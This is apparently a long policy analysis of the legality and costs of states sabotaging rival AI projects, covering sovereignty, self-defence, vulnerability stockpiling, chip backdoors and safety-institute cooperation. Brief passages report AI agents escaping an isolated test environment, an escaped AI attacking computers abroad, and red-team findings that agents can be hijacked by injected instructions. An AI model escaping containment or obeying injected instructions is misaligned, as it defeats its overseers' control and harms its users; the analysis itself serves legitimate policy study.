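In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state over matters that the other may decide freely. B's policy on AI is probably such a matter, but it is less clear that secret sabotage coerces B.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examined almost exactly this case, American sabotage of Chinese AI development, for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They think the purpose of corrupting the data matters most. The operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. A government that only wants to gain six months may therefore be on safer legal ground than one that tells the other state the sabotage will continue until it accepts inspections. This is a difficulty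 for MAIM, because sabotage can't deter a government without putting pressure on its decisions.

Britain's broader idea of coercion might also cover hidden sabotage. In 2022 its attorney general, Suella Braverman, described coercion as depriving a state of control over matters it is free to decide, and gave disrupting energy supply and economic stability as examples. Kurosaki thinks even this would not cover covert data poisoning, because the affected state remains free to choose its policy. New Zealand told the UN meeting that the point at which a cyber operation becomes coercive is "less settled" than the rule itself. Luo (2026) adds in *From Compute to Coercion* that many small operations can together constrain a state's choices without clearly triggering the rules on intervention or force. The gradual interference that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could work this way.

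Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. The Tallinn experts judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of physical force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning would rarely meet that standard, and conclude that carefully designed sabotage could be legal altogether. France and the African Union would disagree, because the saboteur still has to break into a system, which they consider unlawful in itself. The table shows how the answer changes as the attack becomes more destructive.

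| What A does | Sovereignty | Intervention | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the training run | A breach for France, disputed under the Tallinn test, not a separate rule for Britain | Perhaps, if A wants to change B's policy | Probably not |
| Destroys the chips by a cyberattack | A breach under the French and Tallinn tests | Perhaps, for the same reason | Probably, if the damage is serious |
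| Cuts power to the data centre and a nearby town | A breach under the French and Tallinn tests | More likely, given the harm to a public service | Depends on how long the cut lasts and whom it harms |
| Fires a missile at the data centre | A breach | Yes, if A is trying to coerce B | Yes |

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for destroying the chips. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider it a use of force, but that no state has publicly called it one. Lawyers also disagree about power cuts. *Scenario 03*, a teaching case from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), considers them under all three rules.

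A missile strike would probably also be an "armed attack", which gives the victim state a right to use force in self-defence. The ICJ reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States has long argued that any unlawful use of force can qualify. Cuba denies that a cyber operation alone can amount to an armed attack.

The ICJ advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is also illegal when using it would be. A government therefore may not lawfully threaten to bomb a data centre unless it could lawfully bomb it. This matters for the top of the MAIM ladder, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states might threaten assets unrelated to AI. Article 2(4) does not cover threats of sabotage too mild to count as force.

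### Espionage and stolen weights

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying. The Tallinn Manual says that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the methods used may be. Under the strict view of sovereignty, spying by remote hacking would be unlawful because it requires unauthorised access. Austria moved towards that view in 2024, when it counted industrial cyber espionage as a breach of sovereignty.

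By keeping their own hackers legally free to act, the United States and Britain risk having little legal basis to object to the theft of model weights. Such theft leaves the developer's computers working, so the Tallinn criteria hardly apply. Kurosaki compares it with the 2015 theft of more than 21 million people's background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, but a former head of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". The US government would find it harder to accept the theft of weights. The Biden administration put export controls on some of them for national security reasons, though the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

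In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was political, not legally binding, and did not cover espionage for national security. Stolen model weights could serve both commercial and national security purposes.

### Can A claim self-defence?

A state may use force on another state's territory if the other state consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. States might consent in advance through a treaty, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against violators.

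Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states also accept a right to act against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a need so urgent that it left "no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts accepted a looser test, under which a state may act if its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and it would lose its last chance to defend itself by waiting.

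Supporters of sabotage can reasonably argue that an intelligence recursion would be such a last chance. But a company does not commit its government to attacking anyone by training a powerful model, so sabotage fails the other half of the test. Corn and Jensen consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack.

Israel made a similar last-chance argument after its 1981 raid on Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Governments still stretch the rule. In June 2025 the United States justified its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as collective self-defence with Israel, but Israel and Iran were already fighting, so the precedent would give little help to a state that bombed a data centre in peacetime.

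Some states, including the United States, also claim a right to attack an armed group abroad when its host country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023), writing in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, proposes dropping "unable" so that weak states are less exposed. Either version requires an actual or imminent armed attack. The doctrine might become relevant if an escaped AI were killing people from computers in B and B refused to act, though lawyers would have to decide whether an AI system can be an attacker in its own right.

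### When is a company's conduct the state's?

A might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out the rules. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible.

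State A needs a wrongful act by state B, and a private company's conduct is not automatically B's. The conduct becomes B's mainly if the company exercises public powers granted by law, acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something that the government later adopts as its own. Funding alone is not enough. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but did not attribute all the rebels' abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show that it controlled the particular operations. A Chinese subsidy or an American defence contract would not by itself make a developer's training run an act of the state.

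Even if B ran the project itself, A would still have to identify a rule that B had broken. Building a powerful model does not break any general rule. Stealing A's weights might, but a government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty would struggle to argue that it does. Kurosaki observes that without a breach of international law, the victim can only take lawful but unfriendly steps such as sanctions, or plead necessity. Britain's view therefore gives a state's own hackers more freedom but weakens the state's legal case for retaliating.

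Secret corruption is also an odd countermeasure, because a government cannot give in to pressure it does not know about. Before acting, A would normally have to ask B to stop and offer to negotiate, although the articles allow urgent measures and Britain does not accept that advance notice is always necessary in cyberspace.

*Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, a law review note, proposes relaxing the tests for state responsibility so that poorer countries can hold attackers to account. This would help victims of states that use private hackers to hide their involvement, but it could also give powerful states more excuses to take countermeasures over what foreign companies do.

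### Due diligence

A state can be responsible for failing to stop a company even when the company's acts are not attributed to the state. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. It said that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate the rights of other states.

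South Africa told the UN meeting that a state that learns of harmful cyber activity from its territory must take reasonable steps against it. UN experts listed this among their voluntary norms, and Britain and Israel have questioned whether it binds states in cyberspace. The CircleID opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* overstates the agreement by claiming that the experts confirmed it as an obligation in 2021.

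If the duty is binding, B would have to act against an escaped AI once it knew that the system was attacking computers abroad. The duty would have had less effect on the Medicare breach, which OpenAI itself discovered only months later. The duty covers activity that violates other states' rights, which a company merely training a risky model has not yet done.

Environmental law may offer a way round this. States must take care to prevent serious harm to other countries, including harm from private polluters on their territory. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private greenhouse gas emissions. By analogy, B might have to regulate a developer whose model could escape control. No court has applied the rule to AI in this way, and the evidence of danger is much less settled than for climate change. But if the analogy held, B's refusal to regulate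 could be the wrongful act needed to justify countermeasures. For a state worried about safety, this route is probably better than claiming self-defence, and it begins with a request to regulate the company rather than an attack on it.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if B has done nothing wrong, which makes it the most natural excuse for acting against a dangerous private project. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set strict conditions for the plea. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger.

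The wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* is an example of a case that fits. In 1967 it ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested. The danger was obvious, and the owner had little left to lose.

A frontier training run is a harder case. When Hungary abandoned work on a dam on the Danube and pleaded environmental danger, the ICJ accepted in 1997 that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. It found Hungary's fears too uncertain and noted that there were other ways of dealing with them. Few experts would call loss of control certain, and a government that had not tried diplomacy could hardly claim that sabotage was the only way to prevent it. If A's own companies were racing to build the same technology, B could also argue that A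 had helped to create the danger.

The plea of necessity is more convincing when an escaped system is already doing harm and B refuses to shut it down. Even then, necessity cannot excuse an act of aggression, so it could support a narrow cyber operation much more easily than an air strike.

### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening sabotage is potentially a "proportionate and justifiable" response.

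This plausibly describes how governments might feel, but it is weak as a legal claim. The UN Charter does not use the term "act of war". Proportionality limits self-defence and countermeasures, but a proportionate response still needs its own legal basis. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. A government may therefore become frighteningly strong without attacking anyone. If it announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals, it might be making an unlawful threat of force, but the training run alone would not establish such a threat.

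Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that once norms have adapted to the danger, governments will have little difficulty justifying efforts to disrupt a rival's project. The law has changed in comparable ways before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments accepted self-defence against terrorist groups much more readily than they previously had. But that change followed the killing of almost 3,000 people, and the governments involved openly claimed a legal right to respond.

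Covert sabotage would not change the law in the same way. Kurosaki, drawing on the Nicaragua judgment, explains that a state can weaken a rule by claiming that its conduct is lawful, but not by breaking the rule and denying that it did so. To create a right to sabotage AI projects, a government would have to admit what it had done and persuade other states to accept it, which would sacrifice the secrecy that makes the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder attractive.

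Any new right would belong to every state. American companies have some of the most advanced projects, so they would be among the first lawful targets. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this, since they want the superpowers to restrain each other, but extending the right to countries with little AI industry of their own to lose is a much larger concession. They suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia cited Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A right to attack "bids for dominance" would give it another argument, and the attacker would be the first to judge what counted as a bid.

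### Civilian projects in wartime

If A and B are already at war, the law of armed conflict also applies. A may attack only military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that trains a targeting system may qualify, while one that only serves banks does not. Many sites do both military and civilian work, so A would also have to consider whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A company's researchers do not become lawful targets just because they work on advanced AI.

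It is unclear how far these rules protect a model itself. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data is not an "object", so deleting a civilian company's weights without damaging its machines might not count as an attack on a civilian object. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to give particular attention to protecting civilian data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). China told the UN that technology companies' involvement in armed conflicts makes it harder to distinguish civilians from combatants, a concern that also applies to AI companies with military customers.

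### Voluntary norms and the UN talks

A UN expert group proposed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015 (CircleID, *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, 2026), and the UN later endorsed them. The norms carry no penalties, but a state that has endorsed them faces political consequences for ignoring them.

Under one norm, states should not carry out cyber operations that violate international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical, so B could include AI data centres. The norm would still protect a commercial cloud, which serves the public, better than a site that only trains an unreleased model. It also does not settle whether an operation violates international law.

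States should also protect the integrity of supply chains and try to prevent harmful hidden functions in products. Tampering with chips before delivery would go against this norm. Another norm encourages responsible reporting of software flaws, which is hard to reconcile with stockpiling those flaws to attack AI projects.

States now discuss these rules in a permanent forum, the UN Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. The European Union told the meeting that more than 100 states had published legal positions, alone or through regional groups. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba called for new binding rules. France considered a new treaty secondary, and South Korea and Israel wanted to clarify existing law instead. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) notes that decisions require consensus, which gives every state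 a veto.

AI is likely to take up more of these talks. The previous working group had no mandate to address it, while the new body's chair also co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that delegates have already raised the danger of disruption to data centres. But PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States has said the UN is not the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain.

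The Mechanism's first thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December, and one will cover threats to critical infrastructure. Many delegations want to work through realistic scenarios there, and a corrupted training run would be a useful one. The groups may lack outside expertise, since states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the Mechanism. Scholars from the University of Exeter, whose handbook on cyber law Britain had recommended to the other delegations, were among those kept out of the July session.

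## What does it cost to keep flaws in shared AI software and chips secret?

Hackers can often enter a network with a stolen password or through an old flaw that its owner never fixed. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, said in 2016 that his staff got into most large networks through persistence, without needing a zero-day, which is a flaw the product's maker doesn't know about. A well-defended AI developer should leave fewer easy openings, so a state that wanted dependable access would need zero-days more often. While the state keeps such a flaw secret from the maker, everyone else who runs the product is open to the same attack.

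### One product, many users

American and Chinese AI developers use many of the same chips and software. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, which need Nvidia's drivers. Developers in both countries rely on Linux and on PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta first developed for building and training models. Ray, an American tool for spreading work over many machines, has large users in China, including Ant Group and ByteDance. If an American agency kept a flaw in one of these products secret to break into a Chinese project, American projects would stay exposed too.

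Other attackers are already interested in such tools. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that in August 2026 CISA added flaws in Ray and in MLflow, a tool for tracking models and experiments, to its catalogue of flaws that hackers are exploiting.

An unfixed flaw can also weaken the barriers around an AI system. Developers test models in isolated environments built from widely used software, and a model that is good at hacking might find a flaw in that software that an intelligence agency has kept secret. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. People who favour offensive capability because they fear losing control of AI have to weigh this risk against the benefits.

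The two countries do not share all their AI software and chips. Huawei makes AI chips with their own software, and a secret flaw in these would expose few Americans. Export controls push Chinese developers towards such chips, so the conflict between offence and defence may ease for hardware but remain for Linux and PyTorch.

### Who decides whether to tell the maker

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests in a flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after critics alleged that major attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* recounts. The process has five main steps:

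1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists discuss the case within seven business days and put the options to the Equities Review Board.
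4. The board seeks consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote, which a dissenting agency can contest through the National Security Council.
5. The government aims to tell the maker within seven business days of a decision to disclose. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, have obvious uses for secret flaws. Treasury, Commerce and Energy have more reason to worry about banks, companies and power plants. The other members are State, Justice, Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office.

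Officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret look at how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and ask whether another method would serve the same purpose. They also consider effects on American companies and foreign relations.

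The exceptions to disclosure are broad. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can restrict it, as can sensitive operations, and the details are in a classified annex. Andi Wilson of the think tank New America also objected that the process relied on executive action and bypassed Congress, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). A president could therefore rewrite the process alone.

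The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed in products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included flaws that makers had already fixed. In January 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the first official count, reporting that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years. The office did not say how many flaws the government had kept secret or how serious those were.

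In Britain the decision lies mainly with GCHQ, which published its process in 2018. GCHQ's default is to disclose flaws. A technical panel considers each flaw, an equities board takes the cases the panel cannot settle, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs a committee for the hardest ones. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. Flaws in products their makers no longer support fall outside the normal process.

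Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or hardware there to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker, and generally may not publish before a fix is ready. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an Alibaba engineer reported a serious flaw to the American foundation that maintained the software and the company did not promptly tell the ministry. In 2023, two researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reporting system could pass reports to an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

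### New channels for flaws found by AI

Neither the American nor the British process appears to have been publicly revised in 2025 or 2026, although the security company Rapid7 has called for an update to the American one. The larger change is that the US government may now learn of more flaws. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and coordinates repairs (White House, 2026). Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

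President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in June, and its members include the NSA's director, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so its experts are useful to the clearinghouse. But a company that reports a flaw in a chip driver may fear that the agency will exploit it before the repair is ready. China's 48-hour rule creates the same fear, though the American scheme is voluntary.

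An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the June order also invites AI developers to give the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Defenders could use that time to find and repair flaws, but an agency that also wanted to attack could use it to find some before the defenders do.

### How EternalBlue escaped

The best-known American failure began with EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years to collect extraordinary intelligence. Some had worried about what would happen if it got out.

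In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of them, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A British researcher slowed the outbreak by registering a web address that acted as its off-switch. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack. The Russian program NotPetya also used EternalBlue that June.

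An earlier warning from the NSA would have given victims years to install the repair instead of two months, though the agency's defenders can point out that many had not installed it in the time they had. The NSA also kept the flaw secret until its tools had leaked, so the makers' chance to fix it depended on the agency noticing that it had lost them.

The target of an attack can also learn the secret flaw it exploits. Symantec found in 2019 that a hacking group many analysts link to China had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an American attack on the group's own machines. An agency that used a zero-day against a Chinese AI developer could reveal the flaw to the developer's government in the same way, while it was still unpatched in American data centres.

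### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

A flaw can stop being secret without a leak if someone else finds it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) estimates the chance of this from 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, which a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The study treats the group as a stand-in for a state's hackers. For each year, the researchers calculated the share of still-secret flaws that others had found and made public during it, then removed those flaws from the next year's count. The median yearly share was 5.7%. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, and the share over the whole 14 years was 40%.

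That is reassuring for an agency that keeps flaws secret, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it tracks when flaws become public. A rival service that found a flaw would probably use it secretly, so the dataset could miss it. Ablon's other figures also point to a higher rate. She estimates that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, which implies that roughly 13% become public each year on the exponential curve she uses. Some of those may have become public for other reasons, such as the group giving them away.

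Harvard researchers counted how often two different parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Their first version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the share rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%, according to Naked Security. But some of the apparent rediscoveries were duplicate reports from Google's automatic testing software or from a single person. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), the October revision, covers about 2,600 flaws and puts the rate at 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. Herr and colleagues had also suggested that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they withdrew that calculation because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps.

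The Harvard figure may be too high for an intelligence agency's stock of flaws, because people hunting for rewards tend to search the same popular products and find the easier flaws. But it could be too low, since criminals do not report what they find and the count for each flaw ends when the maker releases a fix. Herr and colleagues mention that somebody had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, but they warn against reading much into such a small sample.

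Small differences in the rate matter less when the stock is large. If an outsider finds a given flaw within a year with probability r, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one of 20 is:

1 − (1 − r)²⁰

If an agency holds 20 secret flaws, its chance of losing exclusive knowledge of at least one within a year is about 69% at RAND's yearly rate of 5.7% per flaw, 93% at Harvard's revised 12.7%, and 96% at the 15% in Harvard's first version. On any of these estimates, the agency should expect such a loss in most years.

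The weak assumption is that each flaw is discovered independently. If two flaws are in the same driver, one search may uncover both. Such linked discoveries make an agency more likely to lose no secret flaws in a given year, but also more likely to lose several at once. A new AI model could link discoveries in this way if many people use it to search the same code.

### What AI does to the odds

AI systems found flaws in 2026 at a rate neither study predicted. In May, Anthropic and about 50 partners reported using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. The partners Anthropic (2026) named in April include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft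 and the Linux Foundation, so the search covers makers of the software and chips that AI projects run on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. But outside security firms, with some help from its own staff, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that about 91% were real. They confirmed the severity of only 62%. Anthropic also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated multistep attacks. This evidence is more independent, but it concerns a different skill, because a model can complete such a simulation without finding any previously unknown flaw.

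The best evidence on rediscovery comes from Linux. The developers of its kernel, the core of the operating system, now require people who find a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day" (the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May 2026 that people using the same tools were filling the private security list with duplicates, and called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026)).

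This evidence has not produced a new annual rate. The duplicates show that AI users often find the same flaws, but not that they find the ones intelligence agencies keep secret, which may be harder to spot. An agency that found a flaw with AI should still assume that others with a similar model can find it too. Until a better model appears, others are less likely to find flaws that only a skilled person could find.

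AI is finding more security flaws, but this has not yet led to many more attacks. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI in the first half of the year and found confirmed attacks using 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. That should ease fears that attackers will use every flaw AI finds. But the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and a spy inside an AI company would try to avoid being noticed.

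Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software. Anthropic expected more fixes because it was still early in the usual 90-day period, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs strange and thought something about the data was "fishy".

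Flaws may be so common that disclosing one hardly matters. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares a program with six flaws, where one repair is a real improvement, with a program that has 6,000. This is a good argument for keeping a flaw secret, but it also makes a stockpile less necessary. If flaws are that common, an agency can look for a new one when it has a target, and Ablon found that developers wrote over 70% of the exploits in her data within a month. Mass repairs also make a stockpile unreliable, because the next update may remove a flaw saved for a crisis.

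### Trackers and off-switches in chips

Governments also argue over features that makers might build into AI chips on purpose. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. In one method, a server in a known place sends a message that only a particular chip can sign, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

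On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, off-switches or spyware, and argued that hackers could exploit a built-in off-switch. Both sides also had commercial motives, since Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones.

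Chinese officials had reasons to be suspicious even without proof. American agencies have altered network equipment on its way to foreign customers, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and cryptographers suspect that the NSA planted a weakness in the Dual_EC encryption standard. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. A tracker is very different from a switch that disables a chip, but an owner who found one might reasonably wonder whether anything else was hidden in the shipment.

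An open location check does far less damage than a secret flaw, because customers know about it and outside experts can examine it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that would let data-centre owners check where their chips were. Remote shutdown is more dangerous than a location check, even if everyone knows about it, because anyone who stole the key could disable every customer's chips, including those of American hospitals and AI developers. A thief could also use the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and his co-authors mention against the states that had agreed to them.

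### A few flaws, for a short time?

Joyce, by then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the American process in 2017, arguing that the government should keep some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Herr, the Harvard study's lead author, did not call for full disclosure either. He told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each more strictly.

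The table uses the same formula to show how much it helps to keep fewer flaws secret, and for less time. It assumes that the risk stays constant through the year. The 50% rate is invented to illustrate what AI might do.

| Yearly chance that outsiders find a given flaw | At least one of 20 within a year | At least one of 3 within a year | At least one of 3 within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 69% | 16% | 4% |
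| 12.7% (Harvard, revised) | 93% | 33% | 10% |
| 15% (Harvard, first version) | 96% | 39% | 11% |
| 50% (invented) | Over 99.9% | 88% | 40% |

At the older rates, keeping three flaws secret for 90 days looks tolerable if the intelligence is valuable. Safety could justify that risk if a flaw let an agency see whether a foreign developer had stopped supervising its AI systems. Even at the invented rate, some officials might accept the risk for a flaw in software that few people outside the target country used.

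To deter rivals by threatening sabotage, a state has to hold flaws in reserve. It cannot know when an intelligence recursion will begin, so to be able to stop one it must keep its access ready for years, with spare flaws in case an update closes one route. These flaws yield nothing in the meantime, whereas a flaw used for spying produces information right away.

Anyone who finds an unfixed flaw in a common driver, including criminals and terrorists, can exploit it. Supporters of MAIM could defend shared exposure as part of their plan, but they want projects exposed only to the major powers.

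The Commerce Department is probably the member of the American board best placed to object. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which asks AI companies to let the government test their models. Those companies would want to know whether the government was also leaving flaws in their software unrepaired.

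## What happens to cooperation between AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Much of what it learns comes from partners who help voluntarily, such as developers who let it test a model before release and foreign institutes that share their results. If these partners thought the institute's findings might reach the government's hackers, they could stop helping.

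### What the institutes share

Test methods are the easiest thing to share, because a set of questions or a simulated network for a model to attack need not reveal anything about any company. Results are more sensitive, because they show where a particular model is weak. Some developers also give institutes early access to models, sometimes with safeguards turned off so that testers can see what the model would do without them. Testers who get past a model's defences learn something that would be valuable to an attacker.

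In 2025 OpenAI gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a chatbot that can operate a computer. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick for misleading the agent. According to OpenAI, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. If an agency had kept these findings secret, it would have had a way into the accounts of OpenAI's customers.

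Findings about Chinese models can also help both defenders and attackers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. It presents such weaknesses as a possible danger to developers, consumers and American national security. DeepSeek could use the finding to repair its model, and a foreign spy could use it to decide whose agents to hijack. The average alone would not help the spy much. The working examples of attacks behind it are more dangerous, but an institute can give those to the developer alone.

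Few of these findings would help anyone ruin a training run, since the institutes mainly test finished models and do not need access to the machines that train them. The findings would be more useful to a government still choosing its targets. Testers with early access may learn how capable the next model is, when the developer plans to release it and how carefully its staff supervise it. An intelligence agency would want much the same information before recommending sabotage.

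### The international network

The institutes set up an international network in November 2024, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain had become its coordinator.

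By mid-2025 members had run three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, the second covered two models in ten languages, and the third covered agents, including how well they resist leaking sensitive information and how well they can hack. The models in the first two exercises had downloadable weights, so the testers did not need any developer's secrets. The American and British institutes have gone further, jointly testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the companies released them.

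The network cannot make a member share anything. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, planned in their mission statement to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate". A member that lost confidence in another could therefore withhold its best findings and still take part in the meetings.

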